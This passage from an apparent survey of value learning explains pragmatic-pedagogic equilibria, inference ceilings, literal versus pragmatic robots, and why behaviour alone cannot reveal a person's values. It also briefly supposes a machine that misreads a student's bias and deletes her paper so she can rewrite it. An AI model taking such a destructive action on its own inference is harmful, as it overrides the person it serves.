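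Let Q be the total reward the pair can expect if they take a given pair of actions now, when the robot holds a given belief and she has a given goal. She chooses noisily by this value:

P(her action | state, robot's belief, robot's action, goal) ∝ exp(beta × Q)

The robot uses the same formula as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem:

new belief in a goal ∝ P(her action | state, robot's belief, robot's action, goal) × old belief in that goal

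It then takes whichever action has the highest expected Q. What remains is to calculate Q itself:

Q = reward now + discount × average Q at the next step

This is a Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation in terms of the situations that may follow it. The next step begins with the robot's new belief, and the average covers what she might do then. So her choice depends on Q, Q depends on what the robot will believe, and the robot's belief depends on how she chooses.

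A program can solve this by working backwards. At the last step, Q is just the immediate reward, because no steps follow. One step earlier, the program looks for a way of choosing and a way of interpreting that are consistent with each other, and it repeats this until it reaches the start. Fisac and colleagues call the result a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

The calculation assumes that she can tell what the robot currently believes, and treats her mistakes about this as part of the noise in her choices. It also assumes that she can see what the robot is about to do before she acts.

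### Soup or salad

In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both dishes need toasted bread, but soup needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. The person and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast.

This makes it hard for her to show that she wants soup. She cannot purée the tomatoes herself, and chopping them or slicing the bread would help with either dish. On her second turn she does nothing. A pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach. A literal robot sees the same moves and fails to work out the recipe. It assumes that she acts as if it already knew what she wanted, in which case she would have no reason to signal.

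Waiting can mean different things in different situations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar kitchen in which a person who wants soup reaches for the tomatoes. If she does nothing, the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich.

Fisac and colleagues then simulated a kitchen with four recipes that the robot treated as equally likely, and calculated how often the pair would cook the right one.

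| Person's reliability | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot | Standard inference |
|---|---|---|
| beta = 1 | 29% | 24% |
| beta = 2.5 | 70% | 38% |
| beta = 5 | 97% | 46% |
| Perfect | 100% | 71% |

At beta = 1 her actions are so noisy that neither robot can learn much from them. At beta = 5 the difference is very large, but the person was simulated and behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted. The person also differs between the two columns, as well as the robot, since in the right-hand column she ignores what the robot might infer.

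Malik and colleagues separated the two changes in their own four-recipe kitchen. They trained robots for the assistance game and paired them with different simulated people. The pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the person was pedagogic. When she ignored the robot's inferences, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise perfectly rational and about 40% if she was not. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the person choosing actions that teach the robot. In a small pilot, Malik and colleagues also found some signs that real people teach robots this way, but they call this result very preliminary.

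Artificial teachers are easier to arrange than human ones. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) had one simulated robot arm demonstrate arrangements of blocks to another. They rewarded the teacher for demonstrations from which it could itself infer the goal, and trained the learner in a similar way. They scored each pair by multiplying how often the learner identified the goal by how often it could reach goals. This training raised the score from 0.15 to 0.62 with 100 demonstrations per goal, and from 0.70 to 0.82 with 1,000. Neither robot had a model of the other, so this was not an equilibrium of the kind Fisac and colleagues describe.

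### Red buttons and blue buttons

Even two players who reason perfectly can settle on different conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to make a robot fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing red for the red object and blue for the blue one is an equilibrium. So is the reverse, because if she expects the robot to fetch the red object when she presses blue, she should press blue whenever she wants the red one. Either convention works perfectly if both players use it, but if they use different ones, the robot brings the wrong object every time.

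Neither convention is mathematically better, but people would usually favour one as the obvious choice. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points. For example, two people who have to meet but haven't agreed on a time might both turn up at noon. Fisac and colleagues suggest that robots will need to take this tendency into account.

Shafto and colleagues had the same difficulty in modelling teaching, because their formulas generally have several solutions. They select one by specifying how a teacher who wasn't trying to be helpful would pick examples, usually at random, and starting the reasoning from there. This would not settle the case of the buttons, because someone who isn't trying to communicate has no reason to press either one, so the reasoning could start only from the colours.

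### The cost of computing an equilibrium

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a single planner can find the best strategy for both players by solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem of planning when part of the situation is hidden. At each step this planner chooses the robot's action and also a complete rule for the person, stating what she would do for every goal she might have. The number of possible rules is

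(number of her actions)^(number of possible goals)

With three actions and two recipes there are nine rules, and with six recipes there are 729.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through them. Each plan the planner considers for the robot already specifies how the robot would respond to each of her actions. Since she knows her own goal, the planner can calculate directly which action would be best for her, or how likely she is to take each one if she makes mistakes. With three recipes and two ingredients, this reduced the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one handled six in a third of a second.

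The problem is still hard in general, even with this improvement. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and no known method for solving such problems stays fast as they grow.

An approximate solution may be good enough, though. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in a simplified version of the block-building game Minecraft without knowing what the finished house should look like. There were over 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A neural network predicts the person's actions and the rewards, and a search program uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. With a simulated builder, the assistant reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158 and raised the completed share of the house from 71% to 80%.

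The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions that real participants needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It could learn from corrections. Once, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. But Laidlaw and colleagues' human model describes someone who acts on her goal and the current state of the building, without considering what the assistant believes. They showed that a machine can play a large assistance game well enough to help people, but didn't test whether people and machines reach a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

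### When one round of reasoning is enough

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, look for games in which the robot can find the equilibrium without all this planning. They count levels of reasoning and stop after four:

- The level-0 person works towards her goal as if she were alone.
- The level-1 robot assumes that it is watching a level-0 person. This is standard inference.
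- The level-2 person predicts how a level-1 robot would respond to each of her possible actions, and chooses with that in mind.
- The level-3 robot assumes that it is watching a level-2 person. This is the robot that actually acts.

One example is a building game with four blocks, played by a person and a robot. The person has one of two shapes in mind. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot each add one more. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

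She wants the low shape and puts her block at the side. A level-0 person who wanted the low shape would always do this, and one who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. If b is the level-1 robot's prior probability for the low shape, Bayes' theorem gives

P(low | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

A prior of 0.25 therefore rises to only 0.40. Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling because a more reliable person could not raise the probability further. The formula already assumes that she never makes a mistake. A ceiling arises whenever the best action for one goal is also among the best actions for another.

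At 0.40 for the low shape, the robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have added one at the side and completed the same wrong shape. Whenever the prior for the low shape is below one third, she cannot get that shape built, whatever she does.

The level-2 person takes the robot's response into account. Each correctly placed block is worth +1 and each wrong one −1. With a prior of 0.25 and a level-1 robot that chooses with beta = 1, Lazarski and Fisac's formulas give these expected scores:

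| She wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start with the top. That block makes the goal unambiguous, so the robot is more likely to finish the job correctly. If everyone who wants the tall shape starts with the top, a block at the side can only mean the low shape. The level-3 robot works this out and adds its own block at the side.

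The inference is certain only if she always picks her best action. With the same scores, the level-3 robot assigns the low shape a probability of about 86% if she chooses with beta = 5, but only 40% if she chooses with beta = 1, which is no better than the ceiling.

The method also needs the imagined level-1 robot to be slightly unreliable. If that robot never deviated from its best guess, it would complete the tall shape whatever she did. Both her actions would then be worth the same to her, so her choice between them would carry no information. As the imagined robot becomes more reliable, the difference in value between her actions shrinks, and she has to choose more precisely for her action to be informative. When the prior for the low shape is below one third, the beta she needs grows exponentially with the robot's beta.

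### Conditions and tests

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal equilibrium for the whole game if two conditions hold. First, each goal's best teaching actions must not also be best for another goal. Second, after her signal, the pair must still be able to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They call such games action-separable. Their algorithm checks both conditions and returns either a list of which actions signal which goals or a report that the game does not qualify. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

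The block game meets both conditions. The paperclip game does not, because a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up 0.02 to send her signal. The first condition also requires at least as many actions as goals, so the Minecraft game, with around 20,000 actions and 10^400 goals, fails it. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work the games in which one action can only narrow down the goals.

The tests are calculations for the block game, with two goals, two possible moves and no real participants. Across a range of priors, as the simulated person becomes more reliable, the probability that the level-1 robot assigns to the low shape levels off at the ceiling, while the level-3 robot's approaches certainty. In one test the level-3 robot overcame a prior of 1%.

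### What "corrigible" means here

In AI safety, "corrigible" usually describes a system that does not resist being corrected or switched off. Lazarski and Fisac use a narrower definition, in which their robot is corrigible if, whatever it believes at the start, the person has some action that will make it help with her real goal. The level-1 robot with a prior of 0.25 fails this test because none of her actions can lead it to build the low shape, even though it is trying to help and would never resist being switched off.

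Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan had earlier questioned whether robots should be pragmatic, because a pragmatic robot depends heavily on the person really trying to teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

But a person can only use this control if she knows how the robot will interpret her actions. Suppose a quarter of users want the low shape and the rest want the tall one, the robot knows this, and all of them place their blocks as if they were working alone. The level-1 robot always completes the tall shape, so it satisfies 75% of users. The level-3 robot satisfies everyone who wants the low shape but fails half of those who want the tall one, because they happened to start at the side, so its success rate is 62.5%. If all the users reasoned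 at level 2 and made no mistakes, the level-3 robot's success rate would be 100%.

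## Do people reason as these models assume, and what does a wrong assumption cost?

A pragmatic robot can do better than a literal one with users who teach it and worse with users who don't, so a designer choosing between the two needs to know how real people behave.

### Showing and doing

People act differently when they are teaching. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had online participants move around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal. Others had to show the right goal to a partner who would see their path, and earned a bonus that depended on how well the partner then did.

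Suppose the goal lies up and to the right, and another possible goal is at the lower right. Someone who moves right and then up will reach it, but for most of the way she seems to be heading for the other goal. Moving up first makes her destination clear sooner. Out of three trials, teachers took the clearer kind of route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. The teachers did so even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it.

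A second experiment gave people more to teach. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which makes eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those only doing the task took efficient routes. Teachers walked through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between coloured tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those only doing the task.

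In Ho and colleagues' model, teachers favour paths from which a literal observer would more strongly infer the right reward function. This model fitted teachers' choices better than a model of efficient behaviour, even one allowed to make more random errors. However, for the goal at the lower right, it predicted no difference between the groups, but teachers swerved more often on the way, perhaps to signal that they were heading straight for it.

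Players lost no points by walking over safe tiles, and both groups won about the same amount. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would teach if they had to give something up to do it, as the person in the paperclip game does.

Ho and colleagues also gave the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which learned the tile values more accurately from the teachers' paths. So a literal learner can benefit from teaching without modeling it.

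### What an average can hide

Most tests of Rational Speech Acts (RSA) put people in the waiter's position and ask what they think a speaker meant. Frank and Goodman found a correlation of 0.99 between people's average bets and the model's predictions, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the noodle restaurant, the probabilities that a literal waiter and a pragmatic waiter give to the twelve combinations of a word and a dish also correlate at 0.99. Both waiters rule out the same dishes and disagree only about how to divide the probability when a word fits two dishes.

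Sikos and colleagues (2021) revisited Frank and Goodman's study in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*. They found that a model of a literal listener who favours the most noticeable matching object fitted the data as well as the full pragmatic model, according to Mayn and Demberg's (2023) summary in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*. However, in their second experiment, unlike their first, people who heard a colour word tended to draw the pragmatic inference.

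Averages can also hide differences between people. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, showed each participant three cartoon creatures and a message from someone who could mention only one feature. Their harder trials have the same structure as the noodle restaurant. For example, the message is "red hat", and the creatures are a purple monster in a red hat, a green monster in a red hat and a second purple monster. The sender could have identified the green monster by its colour but had no unambiguous message for the purple monster in the red hat, which makes it the better guess.

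In the easier trials, the listener hears "red hat" and must choose between a robot and a green monster, both wearing red hats. Participants know that there is no message for "robot". A listener can solve these trials even if he assumes that senders pick a true message at random, because such a sender would always say "red hat" for the robot but only half the time for the green monster. On the harder trials, the same assumption makes the two options equally likely.

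According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the 51 listeners in Franke and Degen's data chose the better answer in 77% of the easier trials and 57% of the harder ones. A waiter who believed the odds were 60:40, and brought noodles 60% of the time, would get close to that 57%. But on each kind of trial, most individuals either chose at random between the two candidates or chose the better answer at least 75% of the time. A group of one person who always solves the problem and six who guess at random would also average 57%.

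Franke and Degen compared a model in which everyone reasons as RSA assumes with one that mixes people who reason at three levels of recursion. The mixed model is more flexible, so it can always fit the data at least as well after the fact. They therefore tested how well each model would have predicted the data in advance, and the mixed model did better, especially for listeners. Franke (2015), in the abstract for a talk on this work, called the model with a single type of reasoner "a very poor predictor of subjects' behavior".

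Even someone who usually gets the right answer may not be reasoning about the speaker. Mayn and Demberg repeated the creature task, then showed participants one easier and one harder item again and asked them to explain their choices. Some had picked the robot because its hat faced the same way as the hat in the message. Across their experiments, 33 of the 38 people who gave visual resemblance as their reason on the easier item had chosen correctly. On the harder item, 34 of the 90 people who said they had guessed were right both times they saw it.

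People who explained their choices differently also behaved differently, though such explanations can be unreliable. Of the 52 people who explained their choice on the harder item by what else the sender could have said, 44 chose correctly both times. When Mayn and Demberg redrew the pictures to remove the accidental clues, the effect became somewhat smaller and the results for individuals became more reliable. Their later study, *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026), found that people with better logical reasoning did better at the task, as did people with better Theory of Mind, the ability to work out what others think.

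These results mostly concern listeners, but a machine that learns values is the listener, so it needs a model of speakers. The evidence on speakers is more favourable to RSA. Franke and Degen's mixed model had a smaller advantage for speakers than for listeners, and the guides in the mushroom experiment mostly chose their words as the theory predicted, although they exaggerated less than it predicted.

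### Two ways to be wrong

If people differ, a machine will sometimes have the wrong model of the person it is learning from. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is worse to assume that someone who is teaching is only doing the task, or that someone who is only doing the task is teaching.

In one example, a robot watches a person cross a park and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that walking on the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

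Suppose the robot starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that grass is forbidden, then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot raises that to two-thirds. A pragmatic robot becomes certain, because it assumes she is teaching and would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. The literal robot therefore infers too little from her choice if she was teaching, and the pragmatic robot infers too much if she was just walking.

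Milli and Dragan prove a general result about these mistakes. Let U(person, robot) be the payoff that the two share. The proof takes three lines:

1. U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person.
2. U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does.
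3. U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

Chaining these gives U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic), so a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. This holds in any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, and for any two neighbouring recursion levels. The person need not be fully rational, as long as her teaching is no worse for the literal robot than her ordinary behaviour.

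However, the result compares pairs with different people in them, and a designer can choose only the robot. If a fraction q of users are teachers, the pragmatic robot is the better choice when

q × [U(pedagogic, pragmatic) − U(pedagogic, literal)] > (1 − q) × [U(literal, literal) − U(literal, pragmatic)]

The ranking shows that neither difference is negative, but it doesn't show which is larger. In the block game, when a quarter of users want the low shape, the literal robot satisfies 75% of users whether or not they teach. The pragmatic robot satisfies 100% of perfect teachers and 62.5% of other users. It gains 25 percentage points with teachers and loses 12.5 with everyone else, so it is better if more than a third of users teach.

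### When "spicy" is just a word

The waiter in the restaurant example can make the same mistake with words. Suppose the diner picks any true word at random. Whether she wants spicy noodles or spicy soup, she says "spicy" half the time and names the dish the other half. The waiter therefore can't infer from "spicy" which dish she wants, and the right odds are 50:50. The pragmatic waiter still puts them at 60:40 for noodles, or 82:18 if he assumes beta = 3 instead of 1.

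This may not matter if he has to bring something and both dishes are equally popular, since either choice is right half the time. But suppose 55% of the diners who want a spicy dish want the soup. After hearing "spicy" from someone who chooses words at random, he should bring soup, which would be right 55% of the time. The pragmatic calculation instead favors noodles by 55 to 45, so he brings noodles and is right only 45% of the time.

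A waiter who knows that only half his customers choose their words carefully can average the two speaker models. If the dishes are equally popular, his odds for noodles are then about 55:45 instead of 60:40. Sumers and colleagues handled the guide's unknown horizon in a similar way. But averaging helps only if at least one of the models is close to how people actually behave.

### Real teachers and the model of them

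To see what happens with real people, Milli and Dragan reanalysed Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, which had 60 participants and eight possible reward functions. Each robot inferred the most likely reward function from a person's path. A random guess would be right one time in eight.

The pragmatic robot assumed that teachers care about their own points and also about what a literal robot would learn from each step:

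value of a step = points + κ × (rise in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function)

The weight κ (kappa) represents how much a person cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan used the parameter values that Ho's group had found to match participants' behaviour best, so the pragmatic robot had a well-tuned model.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot was also more accurate than the pragmatic one when both watched teachers, though the difference was not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the pragmatic robot gained nothing from its model of teaching, even with the people it was designed for.

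This is consistent with the first line of the proof, because the pragmatic robot is the best response only to a teacher who behaves as the model describes. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, as expected.

Not everyone who tried to teach behaved like the modelled teacher. The pedagogic model fit only 70.0% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did. Among people who were only doing the task, the literal model was the better fit for 89.7%. In a simulation where 70% of teachers followed the pedagogic model, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

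Milli and Dragan also tried a model in which each person chooses each step pedagogically with probability α and literally otherwise. The single value that best fitted the whole group was α = 0.5. The pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time when every simulated person had that value, and 90% of the time when each had the α that best fitted a real participant. The individual values tended to cluster towards 0 and 1, so the average described few of the participants, as in the creature game.

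These mixtures cannot fully explain why the pragmatic robot failed to beat the literal one with real teachers, because it would still have won after losing ten points. People must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified, and the pragmatic robot is more sensitive to them. The swerving paths in Ho and colleagues' first experiment are a small example of teaching that their model did not predict.

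### Predicting people and inferring what they want

Milli and Dragan found that the pragmatic robot's inferences did not improve when they gave it the mixture with α = 0.5 as its human model, even though the mixture predicted the teachers' paths far better than either pure model. They explain that a model can be better at predicting what people do and still be worse for inferring what they want.

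They prove that this is possible with a dataset of nine items, which a restaurant can illustrate. Nine diners have each said one word, and we know what each of them wanted. Three wanted spicy noodles and six wanted spicy soup:

| Wanted | "noodles" | "spicy" | "soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicy noodles | 2 diners | 1 diner | 0 |
| Spicy soup | 0 | 2 diners | 4 diners |

Two human models both predict that diners who want noodles use "noodles" two thirds of the time and "spicy" one third. For diners who want soup, Model 1 predicts "soup" two thirds of the time and "spicy" one third, which is exactly what happened. Model 2 predicts "soup" one third of the time and "spicy" two thirds.

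To score the models as predictors, multiply the probabilities that each gives to the nine words actually spoken:

Model 1: (2/3)^6 × (1/3)^3

Model 2: (2/3)^4 × (1/3)^5

Model 1's score is four times as high. To score them on inference, start from 50:50 between the dishes, apply Bayes' theorem to each word, and multiply the probabilities given to what each diner really wanted. Only the three diners who said "spicy" matter here, because both models identify the dish with certainty from either of the other words. For "spicy", Model 1 gives each dish a probability of 1/2, while Model 2 gives 1/3 to noodles and 2/3 to soup. One of the three diners wanted noodles and two wanted soup, so the scores are:

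Model 1: (1/2)^3 = 1/8, or about 0.125

Model 2: (1/3) × (2/3)^2 = 4/27, or about 0.148

Model 2 is worse than Model 1 at predicting words, but it is better at inferring wishes because of the 50:50 prior. Twice as many diners in this group wanted soup as noodles, and Model 2's mistake about how they talk happens to offset the mistake in the prior. With the correct prior, Model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and Model 2 would score 16/125 (0.128), so Model 1 would be better at both tasks.

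Even with a correct prior, a model can predict people's behavior better than another model does and still be worse at inferring what they want. A predictive score counts everything the model gets right, including things that have nothing to do with what the person wants. For example, a model that perfectly predicts how diners greet the waiter but is wrong about when they say "spicy" might outscore another model that can't predict greetings but is right about "spicy". Using the second model would still get more people the right dish.

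Researchers could instead choose the human model that gives the best inferences, but Milli and Dragan note that this is a much harder optimisation problem. It also requires examples where somebody already knows what the person wanted. Ho and colleagues had such examples because they told participants which tiles were safe. Outside an experiment, researchers lack this knowledge, because the person's values are what the machine is meant to learn.

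### Does a more responsive robot answer the objection?

Lazarski and Fisac replied that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. They added that literal robots have a known tendency to be overconfident.

The block game can test this reply. Suppose that everyone who wants the tall shape puts the first block at the side out of habit. The pragmatic robot mistakes this for a signal that they want the low shape, so it gets their goal wrong every time. If a quarter of users want the low shape, the pragmatic robot satisfies only that quarter, while the literal robot satisfies the other 75%. The pragmatic robot therefore does worse than the literal one here, even though it responds to what its users do.

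These users could, however, get the tall shape from the pragmatic robot by learning to start with the top block, and its success rate would rise to 100% once everyone had learned this. The quarter of users who want the low shape can't get it from the literal robot, whatever they learn.

Lazarski and Fisac are therefore right about what people could achieve if they knew how the robot would interpret them, but this doesn't answer Milli and Dragan's objection, which is about people who don't know. The reply is more convincing for a robot used every day than for one met once, and where mistakes are minor than where they do lasting harm. It is still unclear whether a few failures would be enough for people to work out how the robot interprets them, because Lazarski and Fisac had no human participants and Ho and colleagues' teachers got no feedback while teaching.

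Milli and Dragan suggest making it easier for people to teach the robot instead. The literal robot also learned more from people who were trying to teach it, so a simple robot that is easy to teach might do better than a sophisticated one that has to guess how people are teaching.

### What language models assume about people

Researchers can infer a large language model's assumptions about people from its predictions, even though it has no explicit human model to inspect. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models' predictions of 9,831 choices that people had made between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The standard rational rule is to take the gamble with the higher expected value, meaning the average payout. People often don't follow it. For example, many will take a long shot at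 a prize but turn down a good chance of winning for a smaller, certain amount.

When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason step by step and predict what a person would choose, its predictions correlated with the rational rule at 0.94, but people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with those choices at 0.61. More capable models generally predicted more rational choices. Predictions from the smaller of two Llama 3 models correlated with the rule at 0.57, and those from the larger at 0.80. When asked to predict what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o came closer to people's actual choices than when asked about people.

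Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. The models compared 47 decisions about sweets and judged which showed a stronger preference for a particular sweet. For instance, choosing it over two others together is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking from an earlier experiment. With electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

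GPT-4o therefore resembled people in how it interpreted others, but not in how it expected them to act. People also tend to assume that others are more rational than they are, so someone checking the model's inferences would probably make the same error and find it hard to notice. If the model and the checker were both shown a woman going to café B every day, both might infer that she prefers it to café A, even though she has never heard of café A.

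The same assumption could affect systems that use a language model to estimate how likely a person with given preferences would be to say something. If the model overestimates how rationally people choose their words, the system will infer too much from them, like the pragmatic waiter. This is only a possibility, since Liu and colleagues used gambles and sweets in their experiments rather than conversation. They ran the preference experiments in April and May 2024, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

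In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of language models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. On questions about preferences, the answers became more like people's as the models became larger or more advanced. On questions about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave rational answers. But the experiments tested the models' own choices, and a model that chooses as people do could still predict that people will choose more rationally than they do.

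## Can a person's values be told apart from their mistakes?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour alone cannot reveal her values. Even if an observer knew what she would do in every possible situation, her behaviour would still fit every possible set of values.

They call whatever turns a person's values into behaviour her planner. It includes her reasoning, her biases and her blind spots:

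behaviour = planner(reward function)

The observer knows the left side and has to work out both parts of the right side. If a woman goes to café B every day, at least three pairs fit:

- She prefers B, and her planner picks what she likes best.
- She prefers A, and her planner picks what she likes least.
- She doesn't care, and her planner sends her to B whatever her values are.

The proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the behaviour the observer saw.

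Noisy rationality has the same problem if beta can be negative, because the formula depends only on beta times value. If beta is 1 and she values one café 1 more than the other, she goes to it 73% of the time. She would go just as often if beta were −1 and she valued it 1 less than the other. Both explanations give every visit the same probability, so even a thousand visits don't change the observer's odds between them.

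Some ambiguity about values is harmless, such as whether both cafés are worth ten more to her, but these explanations imply opposite actions. Whatever a machine does for this woman, its regret (the shortfall from the best it could have done) is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the truth

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually favour the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument has three steps:

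1. Running a planner on a reward function reproduces the person's behaviour. A pair that fits therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer who has a description of the behaviour can turn it into an absurd pair with a few more lines. One such pair has a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
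3. Absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

According to that absurd pair, she has never made a mistake in her life.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is a good deal more complex, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a description of behaviour alone may not contain the answer.

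Even if the conjecture is wrong, we can't use simplicity to distinguish the true pair from the pair with both the reward function and the planner reversed. Reversing both takes only a couple of minus signs, so "she wants X and is fairly sensible" is about as simple as "she wants the opposite of X and is fairly perverse". Both results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest code, but they would have to know the true pair first.

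Paul Christiano (2015) described this difficulty earlier, without the theorem, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. He considered this problem wide open.

Christiano is mainly concerned with machines that are meant to make better decisions than people. A machine that perfectly predicts what someone would do can only imitate her. To improve on her decisions, it has to know which of them were mistakes, so he says that the error model, which describes how people go wrong, "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". He accepts that a simple error model can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving, but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city. He also thinks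 cognitive science may eventually show that the question of how to separate values from mistakes was not well defined, which is close to Sugden's doubt that there is a rational agent inside the shell.

### Building a known bias into the model

One response is to list some likely mistakes and include them in the human model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people give too much weight to whatever is immediately available. Someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Their model divides the value of an outcome by a number that grows with the delay:

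value now = value on arrival / (1 + k × delay)

The constant k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k = 1 and someone values a vegetarian meal at 18 and donuts at 10. Her shortest route to the vegetarian café goes past a donut shop.

| Where she is | Donuts | Vegetarian meal |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps from the donuts, seven from the café | 10/6 = 1.67 | 18/8 = 2.25 |
| At the donut shop, two steps from the café | 10/1 = 10 | 18/3 = 6 |

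She sets out for the café and ends up eating donuts. Evans and colleagues call her "naive" if she doesn't foresee this. A "sophisticated" person with the same tastes knows that she will eat donuts if she takes the short route, and at the start they are worth only 1.67 to her. If a nine-step detour avoids the shop, the meal at the end is worth 18/10 = 1.8, so she takes the detour.

A standard observer would conclude that the first woman likes donuts and the second navigates strangely. Evans and colleagues instead use Bayes' theorem to infer preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise together. In one example, a person eats at the donut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once, after a detour. Their model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. A model without the impatience bias concludes that she prefers donuts and treats the detour as a random slip.

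When 50 people judged the same three trips, 54% said she preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this is hardly distinguishable from an even split. In another experiment, some participants who weren't told what the person knew thought she stopped for donuts because she gave in to temptation, but false beliefs and a plain liking for that shop were more popular explanations.

Planning can also fail because people don't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) models people as planning a little, acting, and then planning again, which lets a machine infer a goal even from a failed attempt to reach it.

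These models avoid the impossibility result by considering only a short list of planners, none of which is perverse. This works if the person's real bias is on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who allows two weeks for a paper, works through the night and still misses the deadline because she underestimated how long it would take. A machine that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing at night, and delete the paper so that she can write it again.

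### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of choosing it from a list. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as she did. Because of the impossibility result, they needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that she is close to optimal or that the machine knows her true rewards in some of the tasks.

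The "people" were programs moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, and others had one of five biases, such as impatience or overconfidence. Each came in versions with and without random errors. The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward a machine could collect by acting on what it had inferred.

| Human model | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
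| Assumes perfect choices | 67% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learned, with known rewards in 7,000 tasks | 90% |
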